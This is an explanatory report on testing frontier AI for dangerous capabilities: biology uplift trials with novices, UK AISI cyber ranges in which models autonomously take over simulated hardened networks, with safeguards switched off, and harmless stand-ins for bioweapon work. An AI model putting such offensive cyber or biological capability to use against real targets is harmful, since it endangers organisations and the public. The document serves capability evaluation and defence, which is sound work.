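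The pilot is more useful for its observations. In early sessions, participants tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model mostly avoided this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed participants down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that a good laboratory task should be safe, realistic, and so hard that almost nobody succeeds without AI. Their own task didn't meet the last criterion, because too many people in the control group could do it.

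The numbers from the larger trial support their advice. Five people in its control group completed the core sequence, so 13 of the 77 AI users would have had to complete it for the difference to be significant. If nobody in the control group had succeeded, five AI users would have been enough. A rule-in evaluation needs a task that novices almost never complete unaided, because then even a few successes are hard to explain without the AI. But if nobody in either group succeeds, the trial cannot measure partial gains. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the task into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Active Site did this to some extent by supplying the DNA for virus production, so that people who had failed at cloning could still attempt virus production.

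They also argue that trials like these should not aim for statistical significance at all, because people vary too much and the groups will always be too small. Detailed observation is the best use of ten participants. But a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know whether a difference is real, and a few hundred participants could be enough to tell if the effect is about twofold.

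### Wrong advice in the transcripts

One explanation for the Active Site result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly. If so, better models would not help novices much. Another explanation is that the mid-2025 models gave poor advice, in which case better models could help by giving better advice.

The published figures for cloning seemed to favour the first explanation. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as though more than 40 people had a sound plan but failed to carry it out in the laboratory.

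In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models more closely. They found that many of those 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong DNA, and another four had the right DNA but chose the wrong method for joining it. The other 29 had plans that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original figures implied.

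Choosing the DNA required no manual skill. Participants had the sequences on a computer, and a model with enough context should have been able to pick the right pieces. But Hong and colleagues noticed that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. AI users made their first requests sooner than the control group, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

With better advice, the AI group might have done much better at cloning. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have completed the task, instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Better cloning alone would also have had a limited effect on the main result. Only 14 AI users produced the virus, so even if all of them had succeeded at cloning, at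 most 18% of the group would have completed the core sequence.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but it does not measure uplift, because a novice still has to ask the question, recognise that the answer is good and carry it out.

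No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing such trials as future work in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, so participants had access to them for only part of it. The forecasters predicted a success rate with AI of 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before the transcript analysis and may have overcorrected for their earlier, much higher forecasts, which they had based partly on benchmark scores.

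### Models and their users

In an essay for METR, Righetti explains that a trial like this measures users' skill as well as the model's ability. Novices may be slow to learn to use AI well, and other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In that case, the trial would underestimate how much the same models could eventually help a determined person.

There is some evidence that novices may not have used the models' full ability. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the amount of text they exchanged with the models over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. In Zhang and colleagues' written tasks, models working alone often beat novices who were using them.

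Other findings fit this explanation less well. People who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more images. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning did predict success. However, people who used AI heavily did not necessarily use it well, and they may have asked more questions because they were struggling. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use.

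Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This gives some support to the tacit-knowledge explanation, since watching someone handle cells may teach a novice more than reading a description. It also suggests that models able to watch a user work and correct mistakes as they happen could provide more uplift than a text chatbot with the same knowledge.

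For a threshold such as CB-1, it makes sense to count the user's skill. But the relevant users are those who might misuse AI, and they may try harder than volunteers paid by the hour, even volunteers who get a bonus for finishing. They may also have years of practice with AI instead of four hours of training.

### Novices and experts

Some critics argue that the trial tested the wrong people. Someone with partial training can question a model more effectively than a novice, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that the model could supply. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on a user's starting expertise and that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will recognise the danger only after AI can already help more skilled users.

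The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Few people have both the skill to attempt one and the wish to. Suppose that one adult in a million would try to cause a pandemic if they could. There would be 250 such people among 250 million adults, but 0.3 among 300,000 people with biology doctorates, which is about 30 years of graduates at the present rate. Novices would then be the larger danger unless an expert's attempt was more than about 800 times as likely to succeed as a novice's.

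That factor is more plausible than it looks, because a novice's chance of completing every step of a real attack may be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that training is unrelated to intent, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. Investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, on an American biodefence scientist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had members with scientific training. Poor planning outside the laboratory made the cult's attack far less damaging than it might have been, and neither laboratory trial tested that stage.

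The two sides are partly answering different questions. People with some training are the better group to test for an early warning, because uplift should appear among them first. Researchers who want to estimate how many more people a model would enable have to test novices as well, since novices would account for most of any increase. A null result among novices in 2025 is little evidence of how either group would do with a much better model, and almost no evidence of how experts would do even in 2025.

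No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work that resembles building a weapon. Righetti considers such trials essential but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and if the task is to create something new, there is no established protocol to judge success against. Experts also differ far more from one another than novices do, so two small groups could be badly mismatched by chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert complete two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of the experts using AI first. Each expert then serves as their own control, but the researchers have to find two equally difficult tasks and make sure that what experts learn from the first does not help them with the second.

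## Whole cyberattacks in simulated networks

Laboratory trials are slow because people have to do the work. In cybersecurity, testers can have an AI system attempt a whole cyberattack in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the attack can't harm anyone. They can then reset the network and repeat the test as often as they like. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from three ranges, and the hardest produced some of the strongest rule-in evidence yet from a planned test.

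### What a range adds to isolated exercises

Each exercise in AISI's narrow cyber suite tests one skill and gives the system the flawed program at the start. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said AISI was moving beyond such exercises because they are unrealistic, limited in complexity, and rarely represent the monitoring that a defended network would have. An attacker inside a company's network has to decide where to look, use what they find on one machine to reach the next, and sustain a plan for many hours.

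A long attack also requires a system to recover from its mistakes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attack, the system will finish about 3% of its attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). If it notices each mistake and gets one more try, it will complete each step 99% of the time and finish about 72% of its attempts. On single-step exercises, the same improvement would raise its score only from 90% to 99%.

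The steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and depend on one another. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that automatically combine known software flaws into simulated networks. The agents produced 1,148 networks. In tests on these networks, leading AI systems were much better at breaking into a first machine than at moving from one machine to the next.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

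AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. The attacker's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which groups the steps into nine milestones for scoring.

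In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reported that the model completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6 was the next best, with an average of 16 steps and no complete attack.

Counting steps lets testers compare models before any of them can finish the attack, but it can also make a large difference look small. Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6, but it sometimes took over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 never did.

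The early version of Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which concerns operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). AISI noted that this was not good evidence of weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

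Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start and left a weak route for them to find. Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. But each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

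### What a few attempts can establish

A single genuine success shows that a system can complete an attack, but testers need repeated attempts to learn how reliably it can do so. They can then calculate a lower bound on the true success rate, which is the rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. Any lower rate would make the result even less likely, so testers can reject it by the usual 5% standard.

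A system with a true success rate of p succeeds in all n attempts with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n), which is about 78% for 12 successes in 12 attempts. When some attempts fail, testers add up the binomial probabilities of every result at least as good as the one they saw. For an upper bound, they add up the probabilities of every result no better than the one they saw.

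| Successes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |
| 11 of 11 | 76% | None |
| 12 of 12 | 78% | None |

Three successes in ten attempts are therefore consistent with a wide range of success rates. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones is also weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the newer one would be at least three successes ahead by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved.

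Even the lower bound of 9% could matter to an attacker who can keep trying. In a range, testers restore the network after each failure, but a failed attack on a real company may alert its staff, who can then close the route. A low success rate is therefore more useful to an attacker who can move on to another company than to one with a specific target.

These bounds apply to further attempts on the same network, and a system that can take over one network may fail on another. To estimate the share of similar networks that a system could take over, testers would have to count networks instead of attempts. Success on one network, even on every attempt, gives a lower bound of only 5% by the same formula. That bound also assumes the network was drawn at random from the networks that matter, which is not true of any purpose-built range.

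### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges and published the first results from the hardest on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed that range in every run that finished.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has three separately administered parts, for corporate use, management and research. The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines.

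AISI gave each model a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of this network. The models received no login credentials and no advice on how to proceed, and AISI had not planted a route through the network.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
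| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI reasonably excluded a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Counting it as a failure would reduce the lower bound on the model's success rate from 76% to 66%.

The results surprised AISI. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models treated the defences as a research problem, forming hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had never seen models work this way in its ranges.

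### Why a pass is strong evidence

A rule-in evaluation needs a threshold, and OpenAI's policy has one that closely matches this test. Under that policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

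Zero Energy is relevant to the second. The models were given only a goal, they worked without human help, and nobody had prepared a route for them to follow. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI now says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached that level. OpenAI has therefore gone from being unable to rule the capability out to ruling it in, which Anthropic had been unable to do in biology.

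The lack of a planted route matters because planted weaknesses usually resemble ones that security students have seen before. A model might complete a range like The Last Ones by recognising one familiar pattern after another. It is harder to see how a model that cannot devise attacks could get through a network whose designers had tried to close every route and did not know which one remained.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure strengthens that argument. OpenAI had placed Sol one level lower, at High, so AISI could compare the two models above the threshold with a capable model below it. If Sol had also succeeded, Zero Energy might have been easier than its designers believed. AISI would not have needed many attempts with Sol to show that it was different. If AISI had made only three, and the models were equally capable, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's and none GPT-6.2 Astra's would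 be 1 in 455.

The Astra models' success also makes Sol's failure more informative. When a range has no planted route, its designers can't be sure that one exists until somebody completes the range. If there had been no route, Sol would have failed however capable it was.

Easier tests barely separated these models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks and Sol averaged 94%.

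However, one model's failure can't establish how often systems below the threshold pass. In the worked example earlier, the rule-in test was strong because only 2% of non-dangerous systems passed it. To show a rate that low by counting, testers would need about 150 different systems below the threshold, and all of them would have to fail. Many runs of one model still count as one system. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The case for a low false-pass rate therefore rests mostly on the design of the network, with Sol's failure as a useful check.

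However, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra consistently discovered serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Two months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in all 11 attempts. The two organisations used different targets, and they may have allowed different amounts of time and computing. They may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on that word, so to apply the definition consistently, a developer would have to specify which defences a target needs to count as hardened.

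### Time and cost per success

Two models have a 100% success rate, so they have to be compared on time and cost instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve was about 2.8 times faster and about 2.6 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some headlines mentioned only the five hours, although a typical run took almost three times as long.

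Testers can also calculate cost per success for models that sometimes fail, by dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. A model that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $400 per success. If a model never succeeds, testers can give only a minimum, which is the total they have spent so far.

Testers can use the costs of individual runs to estimate how a model would do on a smaller budget. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or less. If AISI had stopped every run at $168, the model's success rate would have dropped to about 50%, and GPT-6 Astra's would have been lower. A budget limit can therefore make a saturated range useful again, much as AISI's token limit did for its narrow suite. The estimate is approximate because a model that knew about the limit might have worked differently.

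Tokens are a slightly better measure than price, since prices can fall without any gain in skill. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for the much easier network in The Last Ones. But token counts are also hard to compare when models use tokens of different lengths or do different amounts of work per token.

A lower cost may also add little danger. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* points out that $168 is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker, and neither is $429. The difference would hardly matter to somebody targeting one particular victim. It matters more to somebody attacking as many organisations as possible, because $1 million would pay for about 2,300 runs at the older model's median cost and almost 6,000 at the newer one's. Whether a 2.6-fold fall in cost greatly increases the excess therefore depends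 on whether the threshold concerns one serious attack or thousands.

Neither measure shows how much harder Zero Energy is than AISI's earlier ranges. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but that it cannot quantify the difference precisely. Some press coverage compared the five hours the model took to break into the network with the five months AISI spent building it. Thesis9 notes that the relevant comparison is with how long a human attacker would take.

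Runs are cheap enough that AISI could make many more than the ten attempts per model that were typical for a range earlier in 2026. At $168 a run, 29 attempts would cost about $4,900 and, if all succeeded, would show a success rate above 90%. Showing a rate above 99% would take 299 straight successes and cost about $50,000. Neither sum is large for a government institute. However, more runs on the same network would not show how the model does on a different one, so AISI would probably learn more by spending the money on a second network.

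### What the test left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit what OpenAI's models will do in cybersecurity. This is the right way to test for a capability threshold, since the threshold is meant to help decide which safeguards a model needs. But the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI released the model with tighter limits on higher-risk requests and reserves a more permissive version for approved security professionals. Someone who stole the model's weights would not face OpenAI's limits.

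Zero Energy also had no security team. Software on the machines could block some attacks automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent team time to respond if it had noticed the attack. AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. Stealth may have improved less than other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, and Sol had scored 51%.

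The most awkward limitation was a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. The models still had no login credentials, but Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI acknowledging that they began "from a position of assumed compromise", in effect as intruders who already had a foothold.

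The error weakens the claim that the models carried out an attack from start to finish, because they skipped most of the first stage. It explains much less of their success in the later stages. If Sol had the same advantage, as it seems to have had, the error alone was not enough for a model to succeed. Zero Energy is best read as strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside, and much weaker evidence that they can get in.

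AISI's technical report lists several smaller limitations:

- One layer of Windows security was off because it did not work well on simulated machines.
- The software lacked security updates issued since September.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services and no real users.
- The goal was narrow, since the models only had to gain control and did not have to do anything with it.

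The network's small size could have made the attack easier or harder. A larger network takes longer to explore, but it also has more old equipment and careless users, which give an attacker more ways in.

Other features of the test would have held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or a human directing the model could have improved the results. It therefore describes the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what these models could do on this network, but less so of what they could do to a well-run company, which would have current updates, a security team and no configuration error in the attacker's favour.

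The test also did not measure uplift, such as how much a criminal group would gain from using the model. That doesn't matter for a threshold like OpenAI's, which concerns what a model can do without human help. For a threshold about novices, testers would have to check whether a novice could set the model up, get it into a target network and recognise when something had gone wrong.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

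The NCSC, the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber defence, responded the day the results came out. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the result is not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. These caveats match the test's two main weaknesses, which are that it used a single network and that nobody was defending that network.

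Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, especially those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He added that such attacks would probably be detectable, which helps only if someone is monitoring the network and can respond quickly.

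This is a reasonable inference, though AISI did not test it directly. A model that can defeat good defences can presumably defeat poor ones, and Mythos Preview had already shown in April that it could take over a weakly defended network. It is uncertain whether a model could manage the first break-in, because none of AISI's three ranges properly tested that step, and a company that exposes very little to the internet may still be hard to enter.

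The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It advised them to remove unnecessary internet connections, install security updates within hours instead of days, and take offline any old systems they could not maintain. Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new. He expected open-weight models to offer similar abilities during 2027, which would leave organisations little time.

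The NCSC, an official agency, quickly changed its public advice because of a test, whereas Anthropic's uncertain test results in biology gave it a weak case for asking others to act. But the NCSC had helped to design the range, so it did not need persuading that the test was sound. Its advice would also be sensible for organisations facing ordinary human attackers. Measures that are burdensome and useful only if the models really are dangerous, such as delaying a release, might be harder to justify with a rule-in result.

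### How long a range stays informative

The Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI estimated in February that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, which is roughly how long its engineers need to build such a range. If that estimate is right, a range that is slightly too hard for the best models when work begins will probably be solvable by the time it is finished. Designers therefore have to aim well beyond the best current models, and AISI's failed prediction for 2026 suggests that even experts find it hard to judge how far.

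AISI does not expect progress to slow. The Jakarta Post reported that AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would end.

A range can still be useful after the best models have completed it. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which would show which of them have reached the same level. The range can also help rule out the capability in weaker models, including open-weight ones, although a model might fail because its budget was too small, as Sol might have. For the strongest models, the cost and time needed to complete the range will continue to show improvement for a while.

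AISI is also revising the range to isolate its parts more strictly and to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network. This should show whether models can break in as well as move around once inside. If a model succeeded every time from inside but only 20% of the time from outside, the outside test would again have room to measure improvement, and AISI would know that the model still had trouble breaking in.

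Automation could make new ranges much faster to build. *RangeFactory* produced its 1,148 ranges from 287 distinct chains of flaws, enough to estimate the share of networks that a model can take over. But the method relies on known flaws, and its agents check that each attack works by carrying it out, so every range has a planted route. Passing one is therefore weaker evidence that a model can devise a new attack. Researchers might use hundreds of automatically built ranges to measure how widely a model's skill applies, and a few hand-built ones to test whether it can find a route that nobody planted.

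The most useful addition would probably be an active defence, which AISI has been planning since the spring. It would test stealth, the skill with the weakest evidence, and make the range harder without enlarging the network. But results would be harder to compare, because a model's success would depend on how good the defenders were, and a human team would learn from each attack, so later runs would not be the same test as earlier ones. Testers can reset an AI defender after every run, but they would then be measuring the attacker against only that defender, and they would need to keep using an old version of it to tell whether later models had improved.

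## Harmless stand-ins for dangerous biological work

Testers can safely run a whole cyberattack on a copy of the target, but they can't do this in biology, because a pathogen made in a test is as dangerous as one made by a terrorist. The decisive test would have someone use an AI system to make a biological weapon, and even a test that stopped partway may be illegal. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that making a weapon's components to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 modified DNA sequences to show that suppliers' security checks could miss them. The team never made any of the sequences to see if they worked, having been warned that others might interpret this as weapons development.

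Researchers therefore use a stand-in task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one.

### Choosing a stand-in

A stand-in should also have as many steps as the dangerous project. Each extra step is another chance to fail, so a short stand-in can make a long project look much easier than it is. The stand-in's product has to be safe, which limits how similar the two can be. Hindustan Times points out that real pathogens may need different handling from the benign ones in published trials.

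Tests can more closely resemble the dangerous work when they don't require anyone to make anything. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests based on work with harmful biological agents or on "intentional proxies of those agents". But these tests cover knowledge and experimental design, not laboratory work.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether a stand-in is a good guide to performance on another task. Researchers would describe each task along many dimensions, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and test whether performance on one predicts performance on similar ones. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data, which means that the stand-in predicts more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. This is a weak requirement, equivalent to a correlation above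 0.5. Researchers can also check predictions only on tasks that are safe to run, so any prediction about the dangerous task is an extrapolation.

A recent study of AI-designed viruses illustrates how that extrapolation could fail. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had AI models write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They built 285 of the designs and 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. One of the 16 included a protein that human engineers had failed to make work in such a virus. This provides a rough comparison with work done without AI.

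This is probably a better stand-in for designing a virus that infects people when the model's developers have left nothing out of its training data. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that the developers of Evo 2, one of the models in the study, had left out human viruses. Evo 2 performed poorly on proteins from those viruses, so a model like it could pass the stand-in and fail the dangerous task.

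### AI-directed work in real laboratories

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method of molecular cloning, which involves joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. OpenAI chose a benign system and a narrow task for safety. Over five rounds, the model proposed 44 versions of the joining step, and scientists carried them out and reported the results without adding their own ideas. The model also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

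Most of that gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which alone gave a 36-fold gain. The model's new way of joining DNA was more inventive but gave only a 2.6-fold gain. The most notable earlier improvement to this type of reaction gave about a 2.5-fold gain, so the model roughly matched the best published work on this step. The initial results were noisy because the scientists tried each version only once, and many of the most promising versions did less well when retested. The scientists repeated the final comparison three times.

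OpenAI compared the new method with the standard one but did not have a group of scientists try to improve the standard method without AI. The 79-fold gain therefore does not measure uplift, because biologists with the same laboratory and number of attempts might have achieved much of it themselves.

A robot also tested one of the model's early proposals. The proposal gave a 2.1-fold gain over the standard method when the robot did the work, compared with 2.4-fold when people did it. The robot was good enough to show which method was better, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

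In a larger project, robots did most of the laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and software checked that the robots could carry out each experiment. After more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, the best mixture made the protein for 40% less than the previous record. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27% higher yield.

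The previous record is harder to beat than a standard method, because other researchers had worked on lowering the cost, some with machine learning. But nobody ran the same automated laboratory without GPT-5. A team of biochemists or an ordinary optimisation program might also have beaten the record with 36,000 attempts. The result covers one protein in one system, and experienced people still had to handle the reagents and help improve the procedures.

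The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers procedures closer to those a weapon-maker would need. AISI scored AI-written laboratory protocols out of 10, where a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. It then tried selected protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible. This is evidence that a high score can identify a workable protocol, but because AISI tested only a selection, the results don't show how often high-scoring protocols fail.

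AISI also ran the protocol-writing study mentioned earlier, which did include an internet-only group and found an odds ratio of 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9). For practical work, AISI reports that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no success rate for novices without AI, and the heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

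In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND study from the same month, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held written conversations with three models from 2024 about one stage of making a real, dangerous virus. They judged the models' guidance accurate, but did not test it in a laboratory or compare it with what people could find without AI. They also argue that safety assessments rely too much on the difficulty of learning practical skills. As a counterexample, they describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

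Automated laboratories have since become easier to use. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, it stored a message in DNA and read it back. People still built the laboratory, prepared the reagents, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The system did not work with cells or animals. Turner notes that the AutoDNA paper doesn't measure how much the system would help a novice. He recommends testing what users can do with a complete system, including any screening meant to stop dangerous experiments.

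### From a stand-in to a weapon

The best argument for taking these results seriously is that harmless and dangerous projects share many techniques. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Los Alamos researchers were testing GPT-4o's help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive in 2024, partly to learn about risks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If so, a model that helps someone master those skills on a safe project has also helped with much of a dangerous one.

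Some stand-ins may also be harder than the dangerous work. GPT-5 had to improve on a method that specialists already used, whereas an attacker might only need to repeat what others have done. But GPT-5 could propose dozens of versions that failed and still keep the best one, while an attacker has to succeed at every essential step of a long project.

The main argument against these stand-ins is that they leave out several stages of an attack. None of these projects required anyone to acquire restricted materials, make a large quantity of a dangerous product, deliver it to a target or keep the work secret. Hindustan Times reports that no published study has tested whether AI can help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. Secrecy would also make the earlier stages harder. In the cloning project, the scientists could postpone an experiment that needed a special reagent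 until a later round, but an attacker might not be able to order the reagent without attracting attention.

Good laboratories and expert operators also make a model look more useful than it would be to a novice. A skilled scientist is less likely to ruin a good idea through clumsy technique, and can spot bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong.

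This objection is strong for a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1, which concerns people with basic training. It is much weaker for the company's higher threshold, because a state weapons programme would have its own experts and equipment. For that threshold, the OpenAI projects are more realistic than a trial with novices, although they leave out the later stages.

The projects also don't measure how far a model exceeds either threshold. Nobody has specified how large an improvement in cloning, or how large a cut in the cost of a protein, would count as dangerous. A 79-fold gain in clones doesn't make a model 79 times as dangerous.

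### From separate stages to a whole project

Researchers often test the stages of a project separately because this is cheaper and safer than testing the whole project. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents computer tasks such as writing code for laboratory robots. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the best models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed more creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI was making some technical steps more accessible but could not yet automate the whole process.

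Stage results do set limits on the success rate for a whole project. If a system fails the stages at rates f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ, its overall success rate is at least

1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

or zero if this is negative. The minimum occurs when no attempt would fail at more than one stage, so that every failure ruins a different attempt. The overall rate also can't be higher than the success rate at the hardest stage, since every successful attempt has to get through it.

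| Stages | Success rate at each | Lowest possible overall | If stages are independent | Highest possible overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |

A rule-in argument depends on the lowest overall success rate consistent with the results for each stage. If a system succeeds at each of ten stages 90% of the time, those results alone don't guarantee that it will ever complete the project. An untested stage also reduces this minimum to zero, because the system might always fail it. A rule-out argument needs much less evidence, since consistent failure at one unavoidable stage is enough.

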